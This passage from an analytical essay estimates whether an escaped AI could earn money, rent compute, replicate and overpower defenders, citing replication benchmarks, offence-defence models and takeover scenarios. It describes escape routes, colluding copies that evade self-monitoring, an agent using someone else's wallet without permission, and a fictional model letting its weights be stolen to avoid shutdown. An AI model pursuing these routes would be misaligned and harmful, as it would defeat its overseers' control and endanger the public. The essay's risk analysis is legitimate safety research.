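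The value of Alice's weights to Beta also depends on Beta's alternatives. Suppose Beta could train an equally good model itself in six months, and expected to earn $10 billion a year from it. Alice's weights would give Beta six months of extra earnings and save it the cost of training, but would not be worth a permanent share of the market. Christiano's reasoning makes this situation likely, because investors who see the profits coming will fund several companies at once, so the investment that makes the market so large would also give Alice's customers close substitutes.

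Beta would also be selling pirated goods. Xu and Shulman acknowledge that legal action, loyalty to Alpha's brand and distrust of a rogue AI could reduce Beta's market share. Beta might avoid some of these problems by operating in another country, perhaps one that export controls had cut off from Alpha's technology. It might also own robots or chip factories that made Alice more useful to it than to Alpha. But few buyers would fit that description, and Alice would be in a weak position to bargain with only one or two possible customers.

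Distrust could itself be expensive. Alice has already escaped from one owner, so Beta would have to pay for supervision or retraining before it could rely on Alice, and would face much the same alignment tax as Alpha. Alice could offer to cooperate more fully with Beta than it did with Alpha, but Beta would have no good way to check that the offer was sincere. Neither side could go to court if the other cheated. Beta could take the weights and refuse to pay, or Alice could sell another copy to Beta's competitors.

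The harder problem for the argument is who would control the copy after the sale. If Beta managed to retrain it, Beta would gain most of the new influence, while Alice would have some money and another opponent with Alice's own abilities and far more hardware. If Beta failed to control the copy, it could use Beta's hardware for its own purposes and would have gained much more than cash from the sale. A careful buyer would see that risk and offer less or refuse to buy.

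An asset's value is therefore a poor measure of the influence it gives a thief. Someone who steals a $100 million painting may be able to sell it for only a small fraction of that. If Alice ended up with 1% of the corrected range, it would have between $500 million and $7.5 billion. Alpha's trillion dollars would still be about 130 to 2,000 times as much. Owning its own weights could move an escaped AI from the bottom of Xu and Shulman's original range to the top, but it would also need Beta's hardware to come close to Alpha.

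### METR's estimates from 2024

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR made an early attempt to work out how large a population of escaped AIs could become. It considered AI agents that nobody controls and that earn money, obtain hardware and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR estimated that 5% of the takings from one common crime, email fraud against businesses, would be hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

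The agents might have difficulty buying the best chips because they could not buy them openly as legal companies. METR did not think this would stop them, partly because gaming chips sold to the public made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI. It found no decisive barrier to the agents running enough copies of themselves to do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

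If the agents earned $300 million a year and could rent H100s, a common data-centre chip made by Nvidia, for $2 an hour each, they could keep roughly 17,000 running all year. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte per parameter, a 5-trillion-parameter model needs at least 63 H100s to hold it in memory. The agents could therefore run about 270 sets of chips, or about 27,000 copies of the model if each set served a hundred at once.

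That many capable fraudsters would be a serious problem for the police, but they would have few chips compared with a leading developer. Getting started would also be expensive. Renting a single set of 63 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year, so an escaped AI running on them would have to earn about $3,000 a day before it could save anything.

METR doubted that the authorities could shut down a well-hidden network. After consulting experts, it concluded that competent agents could probably conceal most of the places where they ran. *Personality self-replicators*, an early 2026 post about AI agents that copy themselves, describes a supporting precedent from ordinary computer crime. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers of the Emotet malware and arrested people involved, but it was spreading again within a year. Emotet's survival did not make it powerful, however, and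 a network of AIs would be harder to hide as it grew.

METR did not make this threat a priority even when it published the analysis, and there is a good case for that decision. The estimated income, though large for a criminal, is small for anyone competing with the leading developers, and human criminals could commit many of the same crimes with the same AI models. An AI skilled enough to run a hidden business on this scale might also do more damage by staying inside its developer, where it would not have to pay for its own hardware.

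### What newer tests have found

When METR made its estimates, there was little evidence on whether AI agents could do the individual jobs those estimates required. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, tested agents on 65 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money and hardware, installing copies, and keeping them running. AISI used simulated banks and cloud companies so that nothing could escape.

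The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of them on the hardest versions. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would meet it, and an escaped AI might not get ten attempts. The models used cloud companies' websites well and persuaded some simulated people to give them money. They could not pass the identity checks that banks use, so AISI thought they would need human helpers to get into the ordinary financial system.

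AISI's December 2025 trends report found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. The models were best at simplified versions of the early stages, obtaining money and hardware, and worst at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. In a real escape, an AI would have to complete all of these stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would have a 13% chance of completing them all. AISI also warns that success on its simplified tasks may not carry over to the real world.

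Some AI agents already try to support themselves. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents built with OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work on its own for long periods. They have tried prediction markets, casual online work, issuing digital tokens and applying for jobs. Many attempts fail and some succeed. According to the post, hype makes the successes hard to judge, since some people make their money by selling guides to making money with OpenClaw. These agents also usually rely on a company's model, which the company can cut off, so their earnings are only indirect evidence about an AI that has to pay for all its own hardware.

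A case at OpenAI is easier to verify but provides even less evidence about earning power. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that in June 2026, one of the company's internal research models was testing a cryptocurrency trading app and could not get the free tokens it needed, so it used someone else's funded wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value. The model used the wallet to finish its assigned task, not to accumulate funds for itself.

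Much faster growth might be possible for small models on cheap devices that belong to other people. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study by Zhou and Freeman (2026), estimates that such a model could spread with a doubling time of days. No tested model of 30 billion parameters or fewer could yet complete the whole process, but the researchers expected small models to do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. To show that cheap hardware was enough, they ran a 26-billion-parameter model, slowly, across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each.

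A network of 15 boxes that doubled every three days would reach a million boxes in about seven weeks. That is more than twice as fast as the weekly doubling in the table, but it is growth in the number of boxes, not in influence. A million boxes would run fewer than 70,000 slow copies of a small model. Even if memory were the only difficulty, a leading model of 5 trillion parameters would need almost 3,000 boxes for each copy, and it would probably be too slow to use. The growth would also stop when the network ran out of poorly protected devices.

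Critics dispute even the forecast for small models. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs and told them to spread, and that the machines required no password. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, according to Nolan. His objection is fair regarding how fast a real outbreak would spread, but it is weaker against the finding that a useful, if slow, model can run on hardware worth about $800.

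### Who has the chips

An escaped AI would need large numbers of data-centre chips to compete with a developer, and a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips together needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

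The 17,000 chips that an AI might rent if its criminal income matched METR's figure would be about 0.1% of that total. Keeping even this share would be difficult. If world capacity doubles every seven months, as in the estimate Lermen cites, the AI would have to more than triple its number of chips every year.

About 4 million H100 equivalents belonged to owners other than the five companies. That is plenty for a small buyer, but much of it belongs to other large firms, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who owns the rest. An AI that obtained 1% of it would have the equivalent of about 43,000 H100s, or 0.3% of the world total.

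The company that owns a chip also isn't always the one that uses it. Epoch AI notes that Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers who rent them. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has separately estimated how much computing power five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It finds that the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole.

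An escaped AI could hide among the many honest customers who rent computing power. But it would often be renting from one of five companies, which could check their customers more strictly if they had reason to. Blocking purchases of chips may be easier than preventing the crimes that pay for them, at least for large orders. Rentals of a few servers are much harder to control, because many small firms offer them and ask little about the customer.

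### What income would be left for a rogue

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) states the condition for an AI agent to support itself:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period. The costs are for running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating work that failed. An agent that meets this condition can survive, but it needs a surplus to grow. However much it saves, anyone who shuts down the server or account it depends on can still stop it.

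The size of the surplus decides whether the AI can catch up. Suppose it reinvests everything once a month, while its developer grows 4.7-fold a year:

| Monthly profit on each dollar spent | AI's growth in a year | Time to close a 10,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 3-fold | Never; the gap widens |
| 20 cents | 9-fold | 14 years |
| 50 cents | 130-fold | Just under 3 years |

The AI could not sustain the larger rates for long, because it would run out of customers or chips. But the table shows how much the rate depends on profit margins, which depend on who else is selling the same work.

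An escaped AI can easily charge less than a human, who has to earn enough to live on. It might also undercut legitimate AIs, because it doesn't have to recover the cost of training as their developers do. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a job that uses $2 worth of computing. An escaped AI might pay $3 for the same computing, because it has to rent in small amounts through intermediaries. It could then charge $8 and still earn $5.

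This opportunity disappears as AI companies compete. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model without paying for its training, and could offer the same job for $2.50. If the escaped AI matched that price, it would lose 50 cents on every job. Its higher costs would matter most in ordinary, legal work, where customers can choose the cheapest supplier and have no reason to accept one that avoids questions about its identity.

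An escaped AI might earn more from fraud, extortion and other work that legitimate companies refuse to do. It would not face law-abiding AIs there, but it would compete with criminals who have obedient AIs and can deal with banks in person. The market may also be too small. If 5% of email fraud is worth $300 million a year, all of it is worth $6 billion, far less than the trillion dollars that a company can spend on one model. To compete with such a company, the AI would have to commit many kinds of crime at once, or steal on a scale that governments would treat as an attack.

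A third possible source of income is the AI's own effort. A misaligned AI may produce less than it could for its developer, either because it holds back or because the developer does not trust it with the most valuable jobs. Working for itself, it could produce more with the same hardware. If its developer had been getting half of its potential output, escape would double what each chip produced. But even a tenfold improvement would only narrow a 10,000-fold gap to 1,000-fold.

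An escaped AI would have a better chance of catching up if its competitors stopped growing. Developers might pause because they could not make their next models safe, or because a government ordered them to, and an AI in hiding would ignore the order. If the developer in the last table stopped growing, an AI that earned 20 cents a month on each dollar would catch up in about four years instead of 14. But people would have those four years to look for it, and an AI growing ninefold a year would become easier to find.

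## Is attack cheaper than defence?

An escaped AI with 0.1% of the world's AI chips would lose almost any contest in which both sides got the same results from the same effort. It could still be very dangerous if attacking took much less effort than defending. The *offence-defence ratio* is how many units of defensive effort it takes to cancel one unit of attacking effort.

If effort is proportional to compute and everyone except the attacker works on defence, an attacker with a share s of the world's compute matches the rest of the world only if each unit of attack cancels (1 − s)/s units of defence. That is 99 units for an attacker with 1% of the compute and 999 for one with 0.1%.

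In practice, most compute would go on doing ordinary work, and the break-even ratio falls in proportion:

| Attacker's share of compute | Break-even ratio if everyone else only defends | Break-even ratio if everyone else uses a tenth of their compute for defence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 99 | 9.9 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 99.9 |

Military scholars usually invert this ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a definition under which the balance is 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat an opponent that spends $1 million. In the terms used here, that ratio is one third, which favours the defender. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defend a similar definition against critics who think nobody can measure the balance. Nobody has yet measured it for a conflict between advanced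 AIs, so the debate relies on examples and educated guesses.

### Fifty experts against five thousand

Barak's argument about relative power in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* depends on the safe ratio of defenders to attackers, which he doesn't estimate. When he posted the essay on LessWrong in 2025, readers pressed him on this point, mostly with examples from biology.

Ryan Greenblatt thought that about 50 experts who wanted to cause as much harm as possible could in principle engineer an organism that would kill most of humanity, if they had about ten years and plenty of money and nobody stopped them. A superhuman AI might work faster. Another commenter expected that such an organism would be too hard to make and that people would eventually find ways to counter it.

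Barak, who stressed that he is not a biologist, replied that the ratio is not infinite. He thought humanity would have a good chance if attackers had the intelligence of 50 experts and defenders had that of 5,000 who were trying to foresee and prepare for such attacks. Greenblatt agreed that the ratio was finite, but he thought that it might take more than 5,000 experts to keep deaths below 30% of humanity and that the imbalance could be well over a hundred to one.

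They therefore disagree about whether the ratio is above or below 100, and the break-even point for an AI with 1% of the world's compute is 99. If the ratio were 300, that AI could overwhelm a defence that used all the remaining compute, but an AI with 0.1% could not.

The ratio also depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve. Barak expected killing 99% of people to be at least ten times as hard as killing 90%, because the last survivors are the hardest to reach. Greenblatt thought it would be only about twice as hard, and that an AI might not need to kill more than 90% to take over. In his example, an AI starts with 0.1% of all resources and destroys 99.95% of its adversaries. If their resources shrink in proportion, the survivors have about half as much as the AI, which could then outgrow them.

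By the same arithmetic, destroying 90% would leave the survivors with about 100 times as much as the AI. That would be the worst catastrophe in history, but the AI would still be far weaker than the survivors, provided they could still organise themselves.

Greenblatt nevertheless thought that humans might win a war against a rogue AI, even one substantially more capable than them. He said this would depend heavily on which AIs the defenders could use, since some of their own might be misaligned. He guessed that defence would not be at a great disadvantage once technology had advanced as far as it could, though people might have to live inside sealed laboratories to be safe from disease. He worried more about a period before then, when attackers might have new technology that defenders could not yet counter.

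He also noted that American intelligence agencies might find it fairly easy to stop the 50 experts. Finding a laboratory before it finishes its work may take far less effort than protecting eight billion people afterwards. An escaped AI would be harder to find than a group of scientists, but it would still need a laboratory, supplies, and people or robots to do the work.

### Ten threats at once

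One commenter took little comfort in the ratio being finite. If an asteroid had been heading for Earth in 1825, a finite amount of effort could in principle have diverted it, but nobody alive could have made that effort in time. The commenter expected advanced AI to produce many dangerous technologies within a few years. Humanity would have to survive every one of them, with little time to prepare for each.

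The chance that at least one threat succeeds rises quickly with the number of threats. If defenders have a 95% chance of stopping each of ten independent threats, their chance of stopping all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, they would need about a 99.5% chance of stopping each one.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a later analysis of conflict between many AIs, argues that several imperfect layers of defence can together stop most attacks, because one layer catches what another misses. But it adds that if an attacker can take over by winning in a single field, such as biology, strong defences in other fields do not help.

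Attackers can also choose where to strike. Suppose an AI has 1 unit of effort and its opponents have 99. If the defenders spread their effort evenly over ten threats and the AI concentrates on one, it faces only 9.9 units. The break-even ratio then falls from 99 to 9.9, unless the defenders see the attack coming in time to move their effort or have defences that work against several threats.

Some defences do work against several threats. Checking who buys laboratory equipment, for example, could stop many biological attacks. If one measure had a 95% chance of stopping all ten threats and otherwise stopped none, the chance of surviving them all would be 95% instead of 60%.

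Repeated chances to detect an attack can also favour the defenders. Barak argues that detecting misuse of AI matters more than getting AI models to refuse harmful requests, because someone who wants dangerous information needs to get past a refusal only once but must avoid detection every time. If a plan took 30 steps and each had an independent 10% chance of raising an alarm, the attacker would have only about a 4% chance of finishing unnoticed. The chance would be much higher if few of the steps were visible.

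Barak replied to the commenter that he meant only that people should be able to keep unaligned AIs at bay if people dominated the AIs completely, as the United States dominates North Korea but not Russia. This answers the objection only if the defenders' lead is large enough to cover every threat. If there were ten threats, and each took 100 units of separate defensive effort for every unit of effort the AI had, the defenders would need 1,000 units for each of the AI's. They would be safe only while the AI's share of all effort stayed below about 0.1%.

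### Whether the world is vulnerable

Barak's optimism conflicts with an idea Bostrom introduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

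Nuclear weapons could have been much easier to make. In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes nuclear bombs possible. Fortunately, a bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where people could easily make one from common objects. In that world, Szilard would have wanted to keep the method secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. Sooner or later, students would have worked out how to make a bomb, and a few people would have used one.

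The *vulnerable world hypothesis* holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts that almost everyone opposes.
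- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism exists for solving problems that require countries to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall in global output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because much stronger policing and global governance might protect it.

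In a vulnerable world, a misaligned AI could do enormous damage with few resources, but so could a small human sect with the same knowledge.

Barak rejects the hypothesis because he expects that if aligned AIs dominate, they will find dangerous technologies first, and that governments will respond as forcefully as they did to COVID-19.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because Bostrom's Szilard also discovers the danger first and has good intentions. Discovering a danger first helps only if someone can then develop a defence or control access to the technology. Aligned AIs might well develop defences much faster than the physicists of the 1930s could have, but there may be no good defence against some technologies.

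The evidence from COVID-19 is mixed too. A reader pointed out that the world spent far more on fighting the pandemic than it would cost to create a similar one. The reader thought the measures had worked only because the virus was not deadlier, and feared that governments had used up political support they would need next time. Greenblatt agreed that governments would probably react very strongly to an obviously lethal weapon, but thought lockdowns would do little against the organism he had in mind.

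Barak and Bostrom may disagree less than Barak suggests. Bostrom's hypothesis is about a world where policing stays weak, while Barak imagines one where aligned AIs vastly outnumber unaligned ones and governments can confine people to their homes. Barak's world may already have left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Barak also warns that widespread AI monitoring could make it easier for governments to control their citizens, and calls for urgent research on protecting privacy and security.

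Another commenter agreed with Barak that the hypothesis was probably false, and that things would probably be fine if many groups had superintelligent AIs and most of those AIs were aligned. But the commenter expected power to become much more concentrated, and the most powerful AIs to be misaligned, because companies that put effort into aligning theirs would fall behind. Barak thought companies would have good commercial reasons to spend more on alignment, since AIs need to be aligned to be useful. The commenter answered that an AI that only pretended to be aligned would seem just as useful until it was too late.

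### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

Today's ratio of attack costs to defence costs may not hold when both sides have far more AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that in some kinds of conflict, extra investment by both sides favours attack at first and defence later.

One of their models is about software flaws. A program contains N flaws, of which the attacker looks for A and the defender for D. Each side finds its flaws at random, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows about is:

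E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose that a program has 1,000 flaws, and that an attacker and a defender independently find the same number at random. If each finds 100, the defender will miss about 90 of the flaws the attacker found, and the attacker can use those. If each finds 500, the attacker has about 250 usable flaws. But if each finds 900, the number falls back to about 90, and if each finds all 1,000, the attacker has none.

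Under the same formula, the offence-defence ratio falls as the attack gets larger. If an attacker finds 10 flaws, the defender has to find 900 to leave the attacker only one usable flaw on average, which is 90 units of defence for each unit of attack. If the attacker finds 100, the defender has to find 990, and the ratio is about 10. Stopping a small attacker can therefore take a surprising amount of work, because most of the work is in searching the program thoroughly, whoever the attacker is.

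Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a simple model of ground invasion. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops at a weak point. When both are large, the defender can hold the whole front in strength. They give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

1. A fully defended point holds against attack.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
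3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit gaps.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and has some success if it succeeds at even one.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90% chance of hitting, one missile in ten gets through on average. If the attacker fires a hundred missiles instead of ten, about ten reach the ship instead of one, even though the ship has also fired ten times as many interceptors. The ship can't solve this by surrounding itself with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

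Biology is the most important case for the dispute between Greenblatt and Barak, but Garfinkel and Dafoe left it for future work. Defenders could never prepare a separate vaccine for every organism someone might design. Measures that work against many diseases at once, such as cleaner indoor air, might bring them closer to full protection, though none covers every way a disease can spread.

The software model makes several simplifying assumptions. It assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search, although in practice they write new code all the time. It also assumes that the attacker's discoveries are unrelated to the defender's. In reality, similar tools may find similar flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe show would favour the defender. An escaped AI and the copy still working for its developer might find many of the same flaws, so the developer could repair many of those the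 escaped AI would otherwise exploit.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

The most recent evidence also comes from software. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). He also said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month.

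Repairs on this scale would bring defenders closer to the point where investment starts to favour them, if they found flaws faster than programmers added new ones. But nobody knows how many flaws remain. A repair also protects only the organisations that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw in the old version.

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that this might change. It judged that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

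This is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that they can stop today's attacks without a scientific breakthrough, but it does not show that stopping them is cheap. Suppose that a million organisations each spend an extra £1,000 a year on security, for a total of £1 billion. They would outspend a single gang with a budget of £1 million a year by a thousand to one, but they would outspend 500 such gangs by only two to one, because the same precautions protect against them all. An escaped AI might therefore face defences that people had already paid for to stop ordinary criminals.

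Many organisations have not paid for the defences they need. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find long-standing weaknesses. It predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

The NCSC's judgement also covers only the attacks it knows about, which are likely to be the least stealthy. It described attackers using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. A leading model that had escaped and was trying to stay hidden could be much harder to stop. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC reported on 1 December that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, and called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". It advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. This advice suggests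 that good practice still works but defenders have less time to apply it.

### What defenders are not allowed to do

Even defenders with plenty of compute may be unable to use it freely. In September, Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, because nobody could rely on defensive systems that acted without supervision. An attacker can usually try again if their AI makes a mistake, but a hospital's AI that mistakes a doctor for an intruder may lock the doctor out of patients' records.

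Defenders can hardly do without AI. The blog Planned Obsolescence compares them to police officers who need cars to catch criminals in cars. Checking every decision by hand may make defenders too slow, but without any checks they have to trust their AIs completely.

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that powerful, well-meaning AIs would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. Besides the advantages of attack, he points to people's lack of trust in such AIs and to the AIs' limited resources. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The alternatives he considers are much more drastic:

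- preventing anyone from building AGI, by force if necessary
- defending the world with friendly AIs that do not accept human correction
- building an enormous defence system after an AI has already caused a catastrophe.

Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to do any of these, partly because responsible people would be reluctant to use AI aggressively. The second would also be hard to justify, because people would have to give up control of an AI before they could be sure it was friendly.

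The law creates further limits. As *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out, an aligned AI works for people or organisations that courts can hold responsible, so it has to obey the law. A rogue AI can break into computers, steal money and manipulate people. The analysis describes five legal forms that a defensive AI might take:

| Legal form | What it could do | Main limits |
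|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few powers outside those systems |
| Police | Stop an AI that breaks the law | Has to wait for a crime; can act only in its own country |
| Army | Act against foreign threats | Usually cannot act against its own citizens; may start a war |
| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
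| Adviser to a head of government, or a replacement for one | Do anything the constitution allows | The public may not accept it |

Permission to stop an AI is easiest to get when the AI has escaped against its owner's wishes, because the owner will want help. Permission is harder to get when the owner doesn't believe the AI is dangerous, or wants it to take over. The police could then act only if the AI broke the law, which an AI that gained power entirely through persuasion might never do.

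A delay in legal approval can do as much harm as a refusal. If a rogue AI's copies doubled every three days, they would multiply about 25-fold during a two-week wait for a court order. A defence that would have been strong enough on the first day might be far too weak when the court approved it.

But obeying the law also has advantages. A defensive AI can have lawful access to money, staff and communication channels, and it can work openly with the authorities. The public is more likely to believe its warnings. An escaped AI has to steal much of what a lawful defender can buy, or disguise how it gets it. For thousands of years, law-abiding people have kept most criminals under control despite having to follow more rules, but they have never faced criminals who could copy themselves in days.

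Defenders can also ask for a law that authorises an agency in advance to shut down servers running a rogue AI. The agency could then act within an hour, before the number of copies in the example had grown by 1%. The same power would let a government shut down its critics' servers just as quickly, so the public would have good reason to demand limits on it.

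## Misaligned AI inside its developer, and what it changes about rogue-AI scenarios

A lead in computing power helps defenders only if the AIs on their hardware work for them. A bank that unknowingly hires nine of its ten guards from a gang of robbers has one guard working for it and nine working for the gang.

Suppose that an escaped AI has 1% of the world's compute and its opponents have 99%. If a fraction f of the opponents' compute runs models that side with the escaped AI, the two sides really have:

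AI: 1 + 99f

Defenders: 99 × (1 − f)

The sides are equal when f is about 49.5%. If attack takes less compute than defence, far less compute has to change sides. When each unit of attack cancels 10 units of defence, the AI equals its opponents once it has about 8% of their compute. When each unit cancels 50, 1% is enough.

This assumes that the flawed models actively help the escaped AI. If 60% of the opponents' compute ran models that stopped working, the defenders would still have about 40 units against the AI's one. If those models joined the AI instead, it would lead by about 60 to 40. A flaw that many models share is therefore much more dangerous if it makes them cooperate with the escaped AI.

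### One flaw in many models

Copies of one model share its flaws, and different companies' models can have similar flaws because developers use similar training methods. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that all current leading models engage in *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend.

Suppose that five companies have equal amounts of compute, and that each company's best model has a 20% chance of being misaligned. The danger depends on whether the failures happen independently or all have the same cause:

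| Outcome | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one company's model is misaligned | 67% | 20% |
| At least three of the five are misaligned | 6% | 20% |
| All five are misaligned | 0.03% | 20% |

Misaligned models run on 20% of the compute on average, whether or not their failures have a shared cause. But they are more than three times as likely to hold a majority of it if the failures do have a shared cause. However, if a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe by itself, five independent designs would be more dangerous than one design that everybody used.

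Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment from misalignment that depends on context. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, but it is less confident that it could cope with such a flaw. It calls a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment "somewhat likely to be mitigated", and one from context-dependent misalignment "likely to be mitigated".

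### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Many takeover stories depend on an AI that is far more intelligent than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human ability could win through numbers. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run a great many copies. His estimate has three steps:

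1. Training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ computing operations.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could equally run 300 million copies for a year each.

That would be more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky adapted his figures from a forecast for an AI built around 2036. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more recent estimate in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the hardware used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. That number of copies would fit the size of the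 computing clusters that companies are expected to have by about 2027.

Today's hardware could not run as many copies of the largest models as Karnofsky imagined. Running a hundred copies of a 5-trillion-parameter model takes 63 H100s, so the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 could run about 24 million copies. If each copy worked ten times as fast as a person and equally well, together they could do the work of about 240 million people.

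*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions whether people could manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers who arrived within about a year, or would find uses for them outside certain industries. A developer might also have little money left after training, though one that had just built a human-level AI could probably raise more. The paper still considers a takeover plausible because, in its view, the argument for one does not need so many copies.

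A more serious difficulty is that humans own the servers and can switch them off. Karnofsky replies that the AIs would need somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls a headquarters. They might recruit people to rent property for them, or use a company's servers for their own plans while making the servers appear to do ordinary work. In the second case, the company would keep paying for the electricity, but the AIs would have its compute only until someone found out, unless by then they had weapons or allies that made people afraid to switch them off.

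Karnofsky also assumes from the start that the AIs "coordinate with each other to try and overthrow humanity". When people object that AIs belonging to many companies and governments would keep one another in check, he answers that what matters is the AIs' total strength compared with humans'. That follows if the AIs are all on one side, but he does not try to show they would be.

### Whether the copies would act together

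Identical AIs can have conflicting interests. Two copies that each want the highest score on their own task are like twins applying for the same job. Copies that want as many paperclips as possible to exist share a goal, because each values a paperclip equally, whoever makes it. Whether copies cooperate depends on their goals, and training might produce either kind.

Models from different companies would probably have less in common. Each would face the risk that the other planned to take everything after the humans lost. One might do better by exposing the plot, especially if humans rewarded it with more trust or computing time.

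A conspiracy also has to stay secret. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 0.5% chance of warning a human, the chance that none would is less than 1%. But the copies' decisions would not be independent, because if one copy kept quiet, most of the others in the same situation probably would too. Informants are more likely to appear among models that developers trained separately.

Developers have a practical reason to care about collusion between models, because they mostly use their own models to monitor their own models. 80,000 Hours explains that a company can test a monitor's honesty by showing it staged examples of bad behaviour and seeing whether it reports them. In May 2026, companies mostly did not think collusion was a problem yet and were not running such tests on a large scale.

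Two AIs with different goals might still cooperate if both expected humans to shut them down otherwise, just as rival gangs sometimes work together against the police. Such an alliance lasts only while each side needs the other.

### A scenario with two misaligned AIs and one aligned one

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the group that wrote *AI 2027*, describes an alliance of this kind. Three American companies are racing to build superintelligence, and a Chinese company, DeepCent, is more than six months behind. In September 2027, the leading American company, OpenBrain, develops Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research and hacking. Agent-4's goals conflict with its developers', and it expects they may notice and shut it down.

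Agent-4 could copy itself onto outside servers, but it keeps this as a last resort. An escaped copy would have little compute and no powerful allies, and Agent-4 would have no alibi if OpenBrain caught it. Instead, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, which it can do because it helps with OpenBrain's security.

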